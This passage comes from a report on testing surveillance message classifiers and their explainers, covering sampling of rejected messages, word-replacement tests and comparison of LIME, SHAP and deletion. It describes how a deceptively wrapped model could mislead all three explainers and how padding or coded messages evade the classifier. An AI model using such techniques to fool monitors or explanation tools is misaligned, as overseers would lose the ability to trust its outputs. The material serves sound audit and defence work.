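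This check fails against a good cover story, because a message like "The wedding is on Friday" contains nothing suspicious for a careful reader to find. Reading the sender's other messages may help, as it did with Naseer, who wrote about a long series of brides. Analysts also need to see an email both as its recipient saw it and as extracted text, in case the sender hid text in it.

### Sampling below the cutoff

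Reading flagged messages in full does nothing about those the classifier rejected. To find out what it misses, someone has to read a sample of them. If a share $p$ of the rejected messages is worth reading, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose 20 wanted messages lie among ten million rejected ones. A random sample of 10,000 would have only a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. The agency would need to read about 1.5 million messages for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so finding none in a small sample is no reason for confidence.

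A sample of messages from people in contact with known targets could be far smaller. If one in 100 of those rejected messages is worth reading, a sample of 300 has the same 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The agency could also take extra messages from just below the cutoff, where a sender who knew the classifier would aim. The sample should include some messages with very low scores as well, because targets do not know where the cutoff is and might pad a message heavily to be safe.

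Sampling can expose padding, because a person will usually notice a suspicious sentence among harmless ones. It doesn't work against a convincing code, and a reader who labels a coded message innocent may add an error to the training data.

GCHQ's systems discard most of the messages they don't select and keep analysts from reading the rest, so testers would have nothing to sample. That restriction also protects the people whose messages the systems did not select, and an agency would have to weigh their privacy against any exception for testing.

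### Changing words and comparing explainers

Deleting the highlighted words to see whether the score falls is a reasonable check on a model that wasn't built to deceive, but it can fail on a wrapped model. Replacing the words with others that fit the sentence is safer.

Even a well-designed replacement test cannot detect some text-only attacks. If a sender's rewording makes the classifier rely on a dull word, the highlight on that word is faithful, and replacing the word will lower the score as it should.

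Testers also need to choose some of the words they test without looking at the highlights. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students software that could answer questions about the bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. Six people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result makes sense, since the students already knew they wanted to ask about race. Before anyone sees an explanation, an agency could likewise list surnames, nationalities and other features that should not matter, and then swap them in ordinary messages.

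Some rules treat that kind of testing as an attack. ODNI allows staff to use "malicious techniques" against an agency's AI only for authorised purposes such as testing, and only with advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer. Swapping one surname for another probably isn't a malicious technique, but padding messages to see whether the classifier misses them might be.

Comparing explainers works best when they test the model in different ways. LIME, SHAP and the deletion test all remove words from messages, so a wrapper that detects missing words could mislead all three, and their agreement would make a false explanation more convincing. At least one method should therefore use complete, natural messages.

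When explainers highlight different words, as they often do even when nobody has tampered with the model, a tester can replace one of the disputed words in the full message and run the classifier again. Archived messages can also help, but if two words, such as "parcel" and "Marta", always occur together in the archive, the tester will have to write new messages that contain one without the other.
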